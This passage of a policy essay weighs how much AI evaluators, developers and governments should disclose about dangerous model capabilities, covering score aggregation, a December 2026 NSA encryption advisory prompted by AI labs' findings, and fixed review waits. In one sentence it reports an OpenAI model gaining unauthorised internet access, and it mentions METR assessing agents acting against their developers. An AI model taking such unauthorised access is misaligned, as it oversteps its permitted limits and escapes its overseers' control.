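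Designations would give no information about some models. Participation is voluntary and the framework excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so a strong open model could go without a designation however high it scored. Axios' sources also said that a covered model must have "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a term the framework does not clearly define. If officials raise the threshold as models improve, a rival's old estimates will become unreliable.

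People who have seen the framework may be a better source than this kind of arithmetic. White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. Axios reported the framework's definition of a covered model that day, but the report did not include a numerical threshold.

#### Objections to keeping the rules secret

The secrecy also affects people who aren't trying to evade the rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the government would cover or which "trusted partners" would get early access. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only the big companies have read the rules. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly favour political allies when choosing partners. Hale (2026) reported in TechRadar that by September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit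 over the framework.

These objections are strong against hiding the framework but weaker against hiding the threshold. The government could publish who makes each decision, how it chooses partners and how a developer can appeal, without helping anyone copy a model or train one to pass the test.

In June officials also told the government's public testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo reported that the centre was expected to keep testing models internally. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't infer anything from the lack of results for a particular model. But if it published results for Chinese models and not for the best American ones, outsiders might infer that those American models were dangerous.

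The order probably hides little from rivals as long as the British institute publishes scores for the same American models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* contrasts the two countries and argues that the American vetting system has little influence over what happens to the models it vets.

### Publishing less precise results

Evaluators could combine developers' results to inform the public while revealing less about each developer. If the British institute had published only the average of its two scores on the hardest tasks, readers would have seen 70.0 per cent and could not have told which model did better. But if OpenAI knew its own score of 71.4 per cent, it could have doubled the average and subtracted that score to get Anthropic's 68.6 per cent. If the average covered four developers, each could work out only the average of the other three. Combining results therefore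 hides less from the developers included, which are often one another's closest rivals, than from other readers.

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess companies individually and combine the findings into public reports on the whole industry. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions. This is much better for readers than the November assessment of Anthropic alone. However, the two reports addressed different questions, and the earlier one, which was about the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, may have needed fewer commercial secrets.

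Evaluators could also publish scores in bands. A band of 60 to 80 per cent would have covered both Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5, hiding only a difference too small to mean anything. But a boundary at 70 would have put them in separate bands and suggested a gap that the evidence didn't support. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" had the same problem, because it grouped a figure near the boundary with much lower ones. "Between 1.5 and 2.5" would have been more informative without giving the exact figure. Evaluators should fix the bands before testing, so that a developer can't choose the boundary that suits it.

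Delaying publication makes results less useful for judging where the frontier is now. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than half in three months and more than doubles in six. A rival reading a six-month-old score would have to guess how far out of date it was, but so would defenders. Delay is therefore better suited to details of how a model works than to warnings about what it can do. It also needs a fixed schedule, because if evaluators delayed only alarming results, a delay would signal that the results were alarming.

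For models that companies use only in-house, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposed normalised summaries, which express a quantity relative to a baseline without giving the raw figure. A company might report that its agents did 1.8 times as much research work as in the previous quarter, without saying how much computing power they used. METR's main finding about Anthropic, "twice as fast", is also relative and does not reveal the size of any training run. Such summaries reveal more if outsiders know the baseline. Rivals could estimate Anthropic's earlier pace from the models it released between March 2024 and October 2025, then double it.

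### The case for publication

Defenders can use even imprecise results. The British institute said that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It could therefore conclude that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not tell whether it could attack well-defended ones. This gave ordinary organisations a reason to follow the institute's recommendations to install updates, control who could log in and keep proper records. If Anthropic had been the only source, some organisations might have dismissed the warning as marketing or assumed that no defence would work.

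The second set of scores was also useful. Axios concluded from GPT‑5.5's results that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected, which would have mattered to a company that had planned to spend a year repairing its systems.

The *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Republican Senator Budd, asks the White House to let the American testing centre publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and model developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on faith in institutions when people could have verifiable evidence.

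The alternative is to trust a few evaluators who depend on developers for access. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its launch, it relied mainly on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this, and its later criticism of the August risk report suggests it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. But without the underlying results, other researchers can't tell whether METR missed something.

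An organisation deciding how urgently to update its software can manage with an approximate score if it is published quickly. Researchers need details to find mistakes, but a second evaluator or a parliamentary committee could check those details in confidence. Evaluators could therefore publish broad results quickly while sharing the evidence that would most help a rival only with a few independent reviewers.

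## The December 2026 warning about cryptography

On 2 December 2026 the US government urged the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their older encryption faster, because AI companies had found weaknesses in some of it. Officials did not say which encryption was weak. Outsiders began publishing guesses the same day, and several explained their reasoning in detail. No official source has confirmed any of these guesses, so nobody can yet check their accuracy.

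### RSA, elliptic curves and post-quantum algorithms

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. It also lets a website sign data so that visitors can check where the data came from. Each method relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve.

RSA, which dates from 1978, relies on the difficulty of finding the factors of a large number. Mathematicians have studied that problem for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), a post on a Columbia University website. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, involving points on a curve, and works with smaller keys than RSA. Engineers choose from a few standard curves. P-256 and Curve25519 use numbers about 256 bits long, while P-384 and P-521 use longer numbers and are harder to attack.

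A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so the standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024. These post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

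Cook (2026) explains in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if it gives less protection than they had believed. An attack on a broken algorithm may still cost more than almost anyone could afford.

### From rumour to statement

Rumours spread before the government issued its warning. Cook recalls vague posts that "encryption is broken", then claims about both RSA and elliptic curves, and by 5 December a claim about elliptic curves alone. On 30 November the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices the same day. Anyone following AI news could therefore already tell that leading models were making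 progress in cryptography.

On 2 December the NSA issued an advisory and a press release. It also joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office in a statement about the AI companies' discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the three agencies said the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, endorsed the guidance.

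Much of the advice was due anyway. Vought (2026) told government departments in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that an executive order in June had accelerated the federal move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for national security systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. A rival would have learned very little from another call to hurry a month before a deadline. But the mention of the AI companies' discoveries was new, and it led people to search the advisory for clues.

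Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In a short statement late that day, NIST expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and promised earlier retirement dates for the older ones, but it named no algorithm either (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

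Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The Financial Times had already reported this on 3 December, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies named no algorithm and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

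Some information about the dates came out anyway. On 6 December one of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October. A rival could combine this with the labs' statement and guess that Anthropic had found a cryptographic weakness by October. The guess could be wrong, since the NSA may have asked for a pause before Anthropic had anything to report. Google's pause, which began in November, is harder to interpret, because Google did not sign the labs' statement and may have found nothing.

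### Reading the advisory line by line

Filippo Valsorda maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), written on the day of the advisory, compares the advisory's instructions with two lists of algorithms that the NSA approves for national security systems. CNSA 1.0, from 2015, allows RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits and the larger elliptic curves. CNSA 2.0, from 2022, requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA in their largest sizes.

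The last column of the table gives other reasons why the NSA might have written each instruction.

| Instruction in the advisory | Valsorda's inference | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move to post-quantum cryptography (CNSA 2.0 appears only in a footnote) | The NSA has no new worry about ML-KEM or ML-DSA | The NSA wanted to reach a wider audience |
| Look for algorithms on neither list, such as curves other than P-384 and P-521 | P-256 and Curve25519 are suspect | Neither list included them anyway |
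| Look for pairing-based cryptography | Most of it uses curves of about 256 bits, so this is another hint | Neither list included it anyway |
| Look for DSA and old Diffie–Hellman settings | None, because they were already obsolete | Routine tidying |
| Follow a published standard if a hybrid is needed | The NSA is in such a hurry that it accepts hybrids, which it used to oppose | Hybrids are already widely available |
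| Use 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for the certificates at the root of a system | Both will do as stopgaps | Both are weaker than people thought, but still adequate |

A hybrid combines a post-quantum algorithm with an older one, so an attacker has to break both. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", but that RSA and P-384 might be fine for now.

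The algorithms that the NSA flagged are weaker evidence than they look. The NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015, so any routine reminder since then to check for unapproved algorithms would have flagged that curve. The algorithms it kept are better evidence, because it would have had to withdraw any that had become dangerous. It was also advising the operators of US classified networks, so it could hardly mislead foreign readers by recommending an algorithm it knew to be weak without putting those networks at risk.

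Suppose an observer thinks the weak encryption is equally likely to be RSA, all elliptic curves, or only the 256-bit ones. If only the 256-bit curves were weak, the NSA would certainly keep RSA and P-384. If RSA were weak, there might be a 10 per cent chance that it would keep both, perhaps because long RSA keys were still strong enough for a few months. If all elliptic curves were weak, that chance might be 20 per cent. After reading the advisory, the observer should raise the probability that only the 256-bit curves are weak from 33 per cent to 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 77 per cent. That leaves a 23 per cent chance that Valsorda's reading is wrong.

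### What the labs ruled out

At first, some readers connected the warning with Anthropic's lattice research. Otto's report on 2 December presented the NSA's push as a response to that research, and quoted Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA in the long run. If the research had prompted the push, the government would have been urging people to adopt algorithms that AI had just weakened.

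Whitehouse rejected the connection the next day, saying the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. On 5 December the labs also said the two were unrelated and that their findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had good reason to say so, because organisations that doubted those standards might have delayed switching to them.

These exclusions also helped anyone trying to work out what was weak. The labs said the weaknesses lay in "the underlying mathematics", which ruled out a mistake in one company's software. They also said the affected cryptography protects the internet, which ruled out obscure methods. Slides by Stern (2026) show that CNSA 2.0, the recommended list of algorithms, still relies on AES, a standard cipher for scrambling data, so moving to that list would make little sense if AES were weak.

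That leaves the older public-key methods. According to Valsorda, the older forms of DSA and Diffie–Hellman have almost disappeared from the main internet protocols, so the warning most likely concerns RSA or elliptic curves. The labs' statement doesn't indicate which is more likely, so an outsider has to judge from the stopgaps in the NSA's advisory.

A rival developer may have been more interested to learn that two companies had found weaknesses separately. This suggests that a strong general model is enough to find one, much as the similar test scores of Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 suggested that attack skills come with general progress. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness, or whether one had started looking after hearing rumours about the other.

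### Readings that disagree

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, knew more than Valsorda because someone had briefed the company. In a post reproduced by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he wrote: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, took this to mean that engineers should treat RSA as affected too, which would contradict Valsorda. But Prince may have meant only that organisations need to replace both, which nobody disputes. He also said he could not give all the details yet, so he may have named a broader category than the real one to protect the secret. The briefing therefore makes his urgency more credible, but does less to settle which algorithm is weak.

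Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. Soghoian reports that Joyce described the move as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Joyce disagreed about the urgency, so he and Valsorda could both be right. Valsorda himself suggested that the threat might not be "widespread" because few organisations could afford the attack. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Axios published a more alarming report on 6 December, which said the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

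Soghoian recounts that Bruce Schneier updated a 3 December post to say a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. If the source had inside knowledge, this strongly supports Valsorda's reading, but the source could have been repeating Valsorda's analysis, which was already circulating. SMBlog also favoured elliptic curves as the explanation for the warning, and inferred from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI had made no progress on factoring. SMBlog relied on Valsorda's analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

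The actions of well-informed companies may be better evidence. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says that Google's Chrome browser is dropping certificates that use P-256 but not those that use P-384. This supports Valsorda if Google knows what the weakness is, but adds no evidence if Google is only following the advisory.

The advisory does not state that anyone has broken an algorithm, and the NSA has not confirmed Valsorda's reading, as Constantin points out. NIST's promised timetable could test that reading. If NIST retires 256-bit curves much sooner than RSA, his reading will look stronger, but a single date for both would not settle the question.

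### The 2015 guidance, reread

In 2005 the NSA urged people to switch from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later it told suppliers that had not yet switched that they should not spend much on doing so and should prepare for quantum-resistant algorithms instead. It also dropped P-256 from its approved list and restored RSA. The NSA said that progress in quantum computing had made elliptic curves a poor long-term solution, and that some older systems would remain in use longer than it had planned.

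Many cryptographers found that explanation incomplete, because a quantum computer would also threaten RSA. Wang also finds it odd that the 2015 list accepted RSA with 128 bits of security but required 192 from elliptic curves. Each extra bit doubles the work that an attack needs. The NSA no longer accepted P-256, even though it was supposed to provide 128 bits, as much as the RSA keys that the agency approved.

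Wang suspects that the NSA already knew of a weakness in elliptic curves and that AI has now rediscovered it. On this theory, the NSA still trusts P-384 because it has had years to study the problem. If Wang is right, the NSA protected government secrets while leaving the public exposed for eleven years, since Curve25519 was long the default in Chrome, Firefox, Signal and WhatsApp.

Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" counts against the theory, but not decisively. He said his agency learned of it from the Americans through classified channels, so he may not know what they knew in 2015. Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can settle the matter.

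The theory also explains the NSA's behaviour only in hindsight. For years the NSA opposed hybrids, and some people inferred that it knew the post-quantum algorithms were weak. Wang now infers from the same opposition that the agency knew elliptic curves were weak. If the NSA's behaviour fits both theories equally well, it is no reason to prefer either. Cryptographers have also misread the agency's secrecy before, when it was secretive about DES.

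Even if Wang is right, the 2015 change did not expose the weakness quickly. Outsiders noticed the change and suspected the right curves, but none is publicly known to have found the weakness before AI did.

### Why a useful warning leaks

The NSA could have told everyone to move to post-quantum algorithms without mentioning the older ones, which would have left the observer in the earlier example at 33 per cent. But many systems cannot move immediately. Valsorda says software support for ML-DSA is far less common than for hybrid key exchange. The NSA also warned in its press release (Design And Reuse, *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*) that some hardware might be impossible to update.

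An engineer who has to install something this month needs to know which older algorithm to use until the replacement is ready. If the NSA recommends one, everyone learns which algorithms it still trusts. NIST had a similar problem when it corrected SHA-0.

A vaguer warning would also have done harm. Soghoian fears that uncertainty will make organisations upgrade in a panic, with less planning and testing than they did before the year 2000, and that important systems will fail as a result. Bitcoin depends on elliptic-curve signatures, and its price fell sharply after the announcement. Within hours, someone moved 50 bitcoin from each of four wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The owners may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests they did not wait for the warning to be confirmed.

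Delaying a warning is more dangerous for a weakness in encryption than for most software flaws. Once a company repairs a software flaw, attackers can no longer use it against the repaired system. But the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. New encryption does not protect the messages they have already recorded, and they record more each month that a warning is delayed.

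The warning gives attackers a hint about where to look. Cryptographers took three to four years to turn such a hint into an attack on SHA-0. Developers with strong AI models may need much less time, and OpenAI's response to rumours about the Millennium problems shows how fast a developer can redirect its effort. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, a rival 90 days behind could match it in January 2027.

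OpenAI and Anthropic don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, although critical ones should finish earlier. The deadline for federal agencies is 2030. If the 90-day estimate applies to this kind of research, hiding which algorithm is weak would protect defenders for only a small part of the time they need. That favours a clear warning, even if attackers can learn from it where to look. The case is weaker if a rival wouldn't have searched without the hint.

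### Whether to restrict the research

The NSA is considering rules that would go much further than keeping one discovery secret. Reuters' sources say that AI companies might need security clearances for staff who do sensitive cryptography work and have to show the NSA any significant findings first. The rules might also limit customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

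The NSA did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the public argument for government control has come largely from others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Clearances would reduce the number of people who could leak a method. A pause would also stop the labs from producing new attacks that someone might steal while defenders were replacing the old algorithms. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so if it saw a discovery first, it could use it for spying before anyone fixed the problem. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on cryptography instead.

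Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of the government's case. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination between the labs and security agencies, particularly when defenders need time. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, which did not mention that they had paused research at the NSA's request.

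Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is a strong objection to a permanent ban. A pause of a few months could still help if critical systems migrated in that time, but it has drawbacks. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to it, and some foreign cryptographers feared that the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it. Outsiders could also learn from the restriction which field was involved before they heard about any discovery, because The Information's report about OpenAI appeared two days before the NSA's advisory.

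A long pause would also make it harder to trust the replacements. Valsorda found Anthropic's lattice result reassuring because it showed that the labs were testing ML-KEM and ML-DSA and had found nothing worse. If the labs stopped testing, the lack of bad news would no longer be reassuring. Giving the NSA a first look could have a similar effect, because outsiders would not know whether a lab had found nothing or the agency had told it to keep quiet. Wang has already considered whether the labs found a better attack on the post-quantum algorithms and the NSA silenced them, though he thinks that would be foolish. Limits on customers' use of AI models, which both companies are already tightening, avoid this problem because the labs can continue their own tests.

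## Applying the same procedure to every model

Outsiders tried to decode the NSA's advisory by comparing it with the agency's earlier lists of approved algorithms. They can infer much less from an organisation that always behaves the same way. A uniform procedure treats every model alike, regardless of its test results. The developer or government decides in advance how it will review each new frontier model, how long it will wait and who will get access first.

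A developer could promise to run the same cyber and biology tests on every new model, wait 30 days, and then give the same 50 organisations access two weeks before the public. Those organisations would include software makers, hospitals and biology laboratories, so the list would not reveal which field worried the developer. A rival that saw a model enter the 30-day wait would learn only that the developer had finished training it.

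Such a rule might have kept OpenAI's first doubts about Astra private. If OpenAI had held every model for 30 days, it would have had its test results before anyone asked about a delay. But defenders would not have had the 25 days of public warning that the August notice gave them.

### Why the promise has to come first

Without a binding promise to apply the same procedure to every model, developers would release their harmless models early and delay only the dangerous ones, so a delay would reveal that a model is dangerous. A developer therefore has to make the promise before it sees the results.

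*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much such a commitment can be worth. In its example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty, and will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the full outcome. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then sees incriminating evidence in 60 per cent of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so she convicts them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

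The prosecutor gains only because he can't change or hide the outcome afterwards. If he could call every defendant guilty whatever he found, the judge would ignore him and always acquit.

An AI developer usually doesn't want its rival to speed up in response to a new model. Suppose the rival speeds up only if it thinks the model is more than 50 per cent likely to be dangerous, and its initial estimate is 20 per cent. If the developer applies the same procedure to every model, the rival learns nothing new and keeps to its planned pace, so the developer has nothing to gain from a procedure that reveals more.

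If the rival initially thinks a model is 60 per cent likely to be dangerous, a uniform procedure doesn't change that estimate, and the rival speeds up every time. The developer would do better to commit to visibly restricting one dangerous model in three and putting the other dangerous models through the same procedure as harmless ones. Of 100 models, the rival could then identify 20 as dangerous. Half of the other 80 would be dangerous, so the rival would speed up after only 20 models instead of all 100. A uniform procedure therefore works best when the rival isn't already worried enough to speed up.

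Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender keeps its promise, and list settings where this is realistic. Sometimes the law requires it, as when American prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the accused. Contracts and reputation can also hold an organisation to a procedure. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. An AI developer could similarly register its tests, waiting time and order of access before it finishes training a model. Outsiders would then notice any departure from the registered procedure.

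A promise can still be useful if developers sometimes break it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a central bank that usually publishes an honest report but sometimes publishes whatever the country's leader wants, and investors can't tell which they are reading. Suppose that one AI model in five is dangerous and that developers launch a tenth of the harmless ones early, against their own rule. The chance that an unreleased model is dangerous then rises only from 20 to 22 per cent. If they launch half of the harmless ones early, it rises to 33 per cent.

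### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, without having established that the model needed them. The company's policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, if a model reached a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or if Anthropic had not yet shown that the model was far enough below that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, acting early let the company develop and test the safeguards before it needed them.

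A precaution like this is weaker evidence than a confirmed finding. Suppose again that one model in five has the dangerous ability. If Anthropic used the safeguards on every model with the ability, and also on 30 per cent of the others because it couldn't rule the ability out in time, an observer who saw the safeguards on a model should put the chance that it has the ability at 45 per cent.

But Anthropic did not treat every model alike. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required ASL-3, so outsiders could infer that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold. Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for stronger protections, which gave outsiders a rough upper limit on how dangerous Opus 4 could be. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Removing them would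 have revealed the result of those tests, so a uniform rule would have had to keep the safeguards in place whatever the result.

Some of the safeguards were much easier to hide than others. Users could run into the classifiers that blocked questions about weapons, but they could not see the limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's computers. Because the model's files are so large, these limits would make it harder to steal the model unnoticed. Customers could not tell whether a developer applied hidden controls like these to all its models or only to the dangerous ones.

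Anthropic's history also shows how easily a company can change a voluntary rule. In September 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic Is Quietly Backpedalling on Its Safety Commitments* points out that when the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy still contained no public definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and referred to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had changed the promise before it came due, and a company could do the same with a promised waiting time.

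### The government preview and the 14-day wait

Under the White House order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order sets only a maximum, so the length of the access can hint at what officials found. If they usually finish with a model in 10 days but keep one for 28, anyone who learns when the access began and ended may suspect that they found something. A staff shortage could also explain the delay, which weakens the inference but doesn't rule it out.

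Officials and developers could prevent this by agreeing to use all 30 days every time, even when testing finishes early. They would also have to preview more models, since only those above the classified threshold qualify. Asking the government whether a model qualifies also suggests that the developer thinks it might, unless the developer asks about every model. The order can't guarantee any of this, because participation is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

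In November, Anthropic adopted a fixed wait of 14 days between training a new frontier model and using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is a first step toward the speed limits on using AI to build better AI that the company's chief executive called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It is meant to slow AI's improvement of itself, but because its length is fixed, it also hides how long any review took.

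The rule applies only to a model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), so whether it is triggered depends on what the model can do. If Anthropic announced the start of each wait, rivals would learn that it had beaten its previous best and when it could put the new model to work, but not whether the model was dangerous. If Anthropic said nothing, rivals would probably not notice the wait, because it takes place inside the company.

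Amodei recommended a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic may increase its own period over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Rivals would learn little about any one model if Anthropic increased the period for all future models, but they would learn a great deal if it increased the period from 14 days to 60 for a model it had just tested.

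### How results leak through the procedure

Even a fixed wait can leak results, because a review takes longer when testers find something they have to investigate. The last column of the table shows the average leak in bits, using invented figures and assuming that one model in five is dangerous. Restricting only the dangerous models would leak 0.72 bits.

| Promised wait | Dangerous models that overrun | Harmless models that overrun | Chance that a model which overruns is dangerous | Average leak per model |
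|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 70% | 20% | 47% | 0.13 bits |
| 30 days | 30% | 5% | 60% | 0.06 bits |
| 60 days | 5% | 0.5% | 71% | 0.01 bits |

A longer waiting period reveals less about models on average because fewer reviews overrun it. But each overrun is stronger evidence that the model is dangerous, since hardly any harmless models take that long to review. A developer should therefore plan for the rare overrun, for instance by deciding the wording of the announcement in advance.

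Exceptions attract attention in the same way. When Amodei announced the 14-day wait, he also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern about one. Readers had some reason to suspect an incident, because OpenAI had delayed training in September after one of its models gained unauthorised internet access. If Anthropic had always left six weeks for a security review before pretraining, it would not have needed to deny one. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, so a longer delay would suggest that its safety or security work was going badly.

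A government exception can be just as conspicuous. The Commerce Department sent its June order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late on a Friday afternoon, citing what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls "undefined national security concerns". Outsiders could not tell what had prompted the order, partly because they had no normal procedure to compare it with.

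The release decision at the end of the procedure reveals the most about a model, because it has to depend on what the tests found. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies. Nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight include conditions for halting its development. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model that reaches the "High" threshold can't be deployed until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A procedure that released such models on schedule anyway would conceal the danger without protecting anyone from it.

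A uniform procedure can hide a result only until the developer has to act on it. If testers find a dangerous ability on day 3 of a 30-day wait, rivals learn of it up to 27 days later than if the developer had announced a restriction at once. The delay is useful only if the developer does something with it, such as warning software makers privately.

### The two lists at an investment bank

An investment bank faces a similar problem when it advises on an unannounced takeover. It must stop its traders from profiting from the secret, but if it suddenly stops trading or recommending the target's shares, others may guess that a deal is coming.

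Banks deal with this by keeping two lists, which Sacks and Blau (2025) describe in *Investment Banking Compliance*. When a company is on the restricted list, the bank may stop trading its shares, recommending them or seeking orders for them. The watch list is confidential. When a company is added to it, the compliance department looks for suspicious trades, but trading and research generally continue as before, except for employees who know the secret.

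A developer could use something like a watch list while its tests were inconclusive. It would keep the model available on the usual terms, but limit how many employees knew about the worrying results and monitor the model's use more closely. This would be reasonable for a minor concern about a model already on sale, but reckless for a model that could break into hospital computer systems, because monitoring might detect an attack only after the damage was done. A bank with a watch list can let ordinary trading continue because the trading isn't dangerous in itself.

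The restricted list is also less revealing than it might be, because banks may add a company to comply with trading rules or just to avoid appearing to act improperly. An AI developer's delays would be similarly ambiguous if its standing rules allowed them for several ordinary reasons, such as security upgrades, and it regularly delayed models for those reasons.

Secrecy could let a bank abuse the watch list, so regulators require records. FINRA's *NASD/NYSE Joint Memo on Chinese Wall Policies and Procedures*, from 1991, set minimum requirements for banks. According to Sacks and Blau, banks need written criteria for adding a company to the watch list or the restricted list and for removing it, and must record the date of each change. For the restricted list, they must also record the time. These records let an examiner check later whether the bank followed its own rules, without revealing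 the watch list to the public.

### What uniformity costs

Most of the delay falls on harmless models. If four models in five are harmless, a 30-day wait imposes up to 120 days of delay on harmless models for every dangerous one it conceals. Developers would have spent some of that time on testing anyway, but the rest is a loss to both customers and developers. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

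If a developer can keep using a model in-house while it waits to release it, the wait delays sales but need not slow research. If the developer must also wait to use the model for research, the delays can add up, because each generation of models helps to build the next. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, the estimates are about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule applies throughout a period of very rapid progress. Lifland regards the delay as a benefit and would make it longer, but a company whose rivals had no such rule might see it mainly as a handicap.

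Safeguards impose a different burden. Anthropic said that the classifiers on Opus 4 needed moderate extra computing and might sometimes block legitimate questions. Those drawbacks are hard to justify for a small model that could not help anyone build a weapon. A developer could exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power, as long as it set that threshold before testing. Rivals would then learn that a model under review was large, but they could usually guess that already.

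A strict timetable could also delay an urgent warning. The developer could reduce this risk by privately contacting affected defenders as soon as it had a result, while keeping the public date unchanged. Ding's model suggests that a confidential channel can work well even if it reaches fewer people. Private warnings would not help a small organisation that nobody thought to contact.

### What auditors gain

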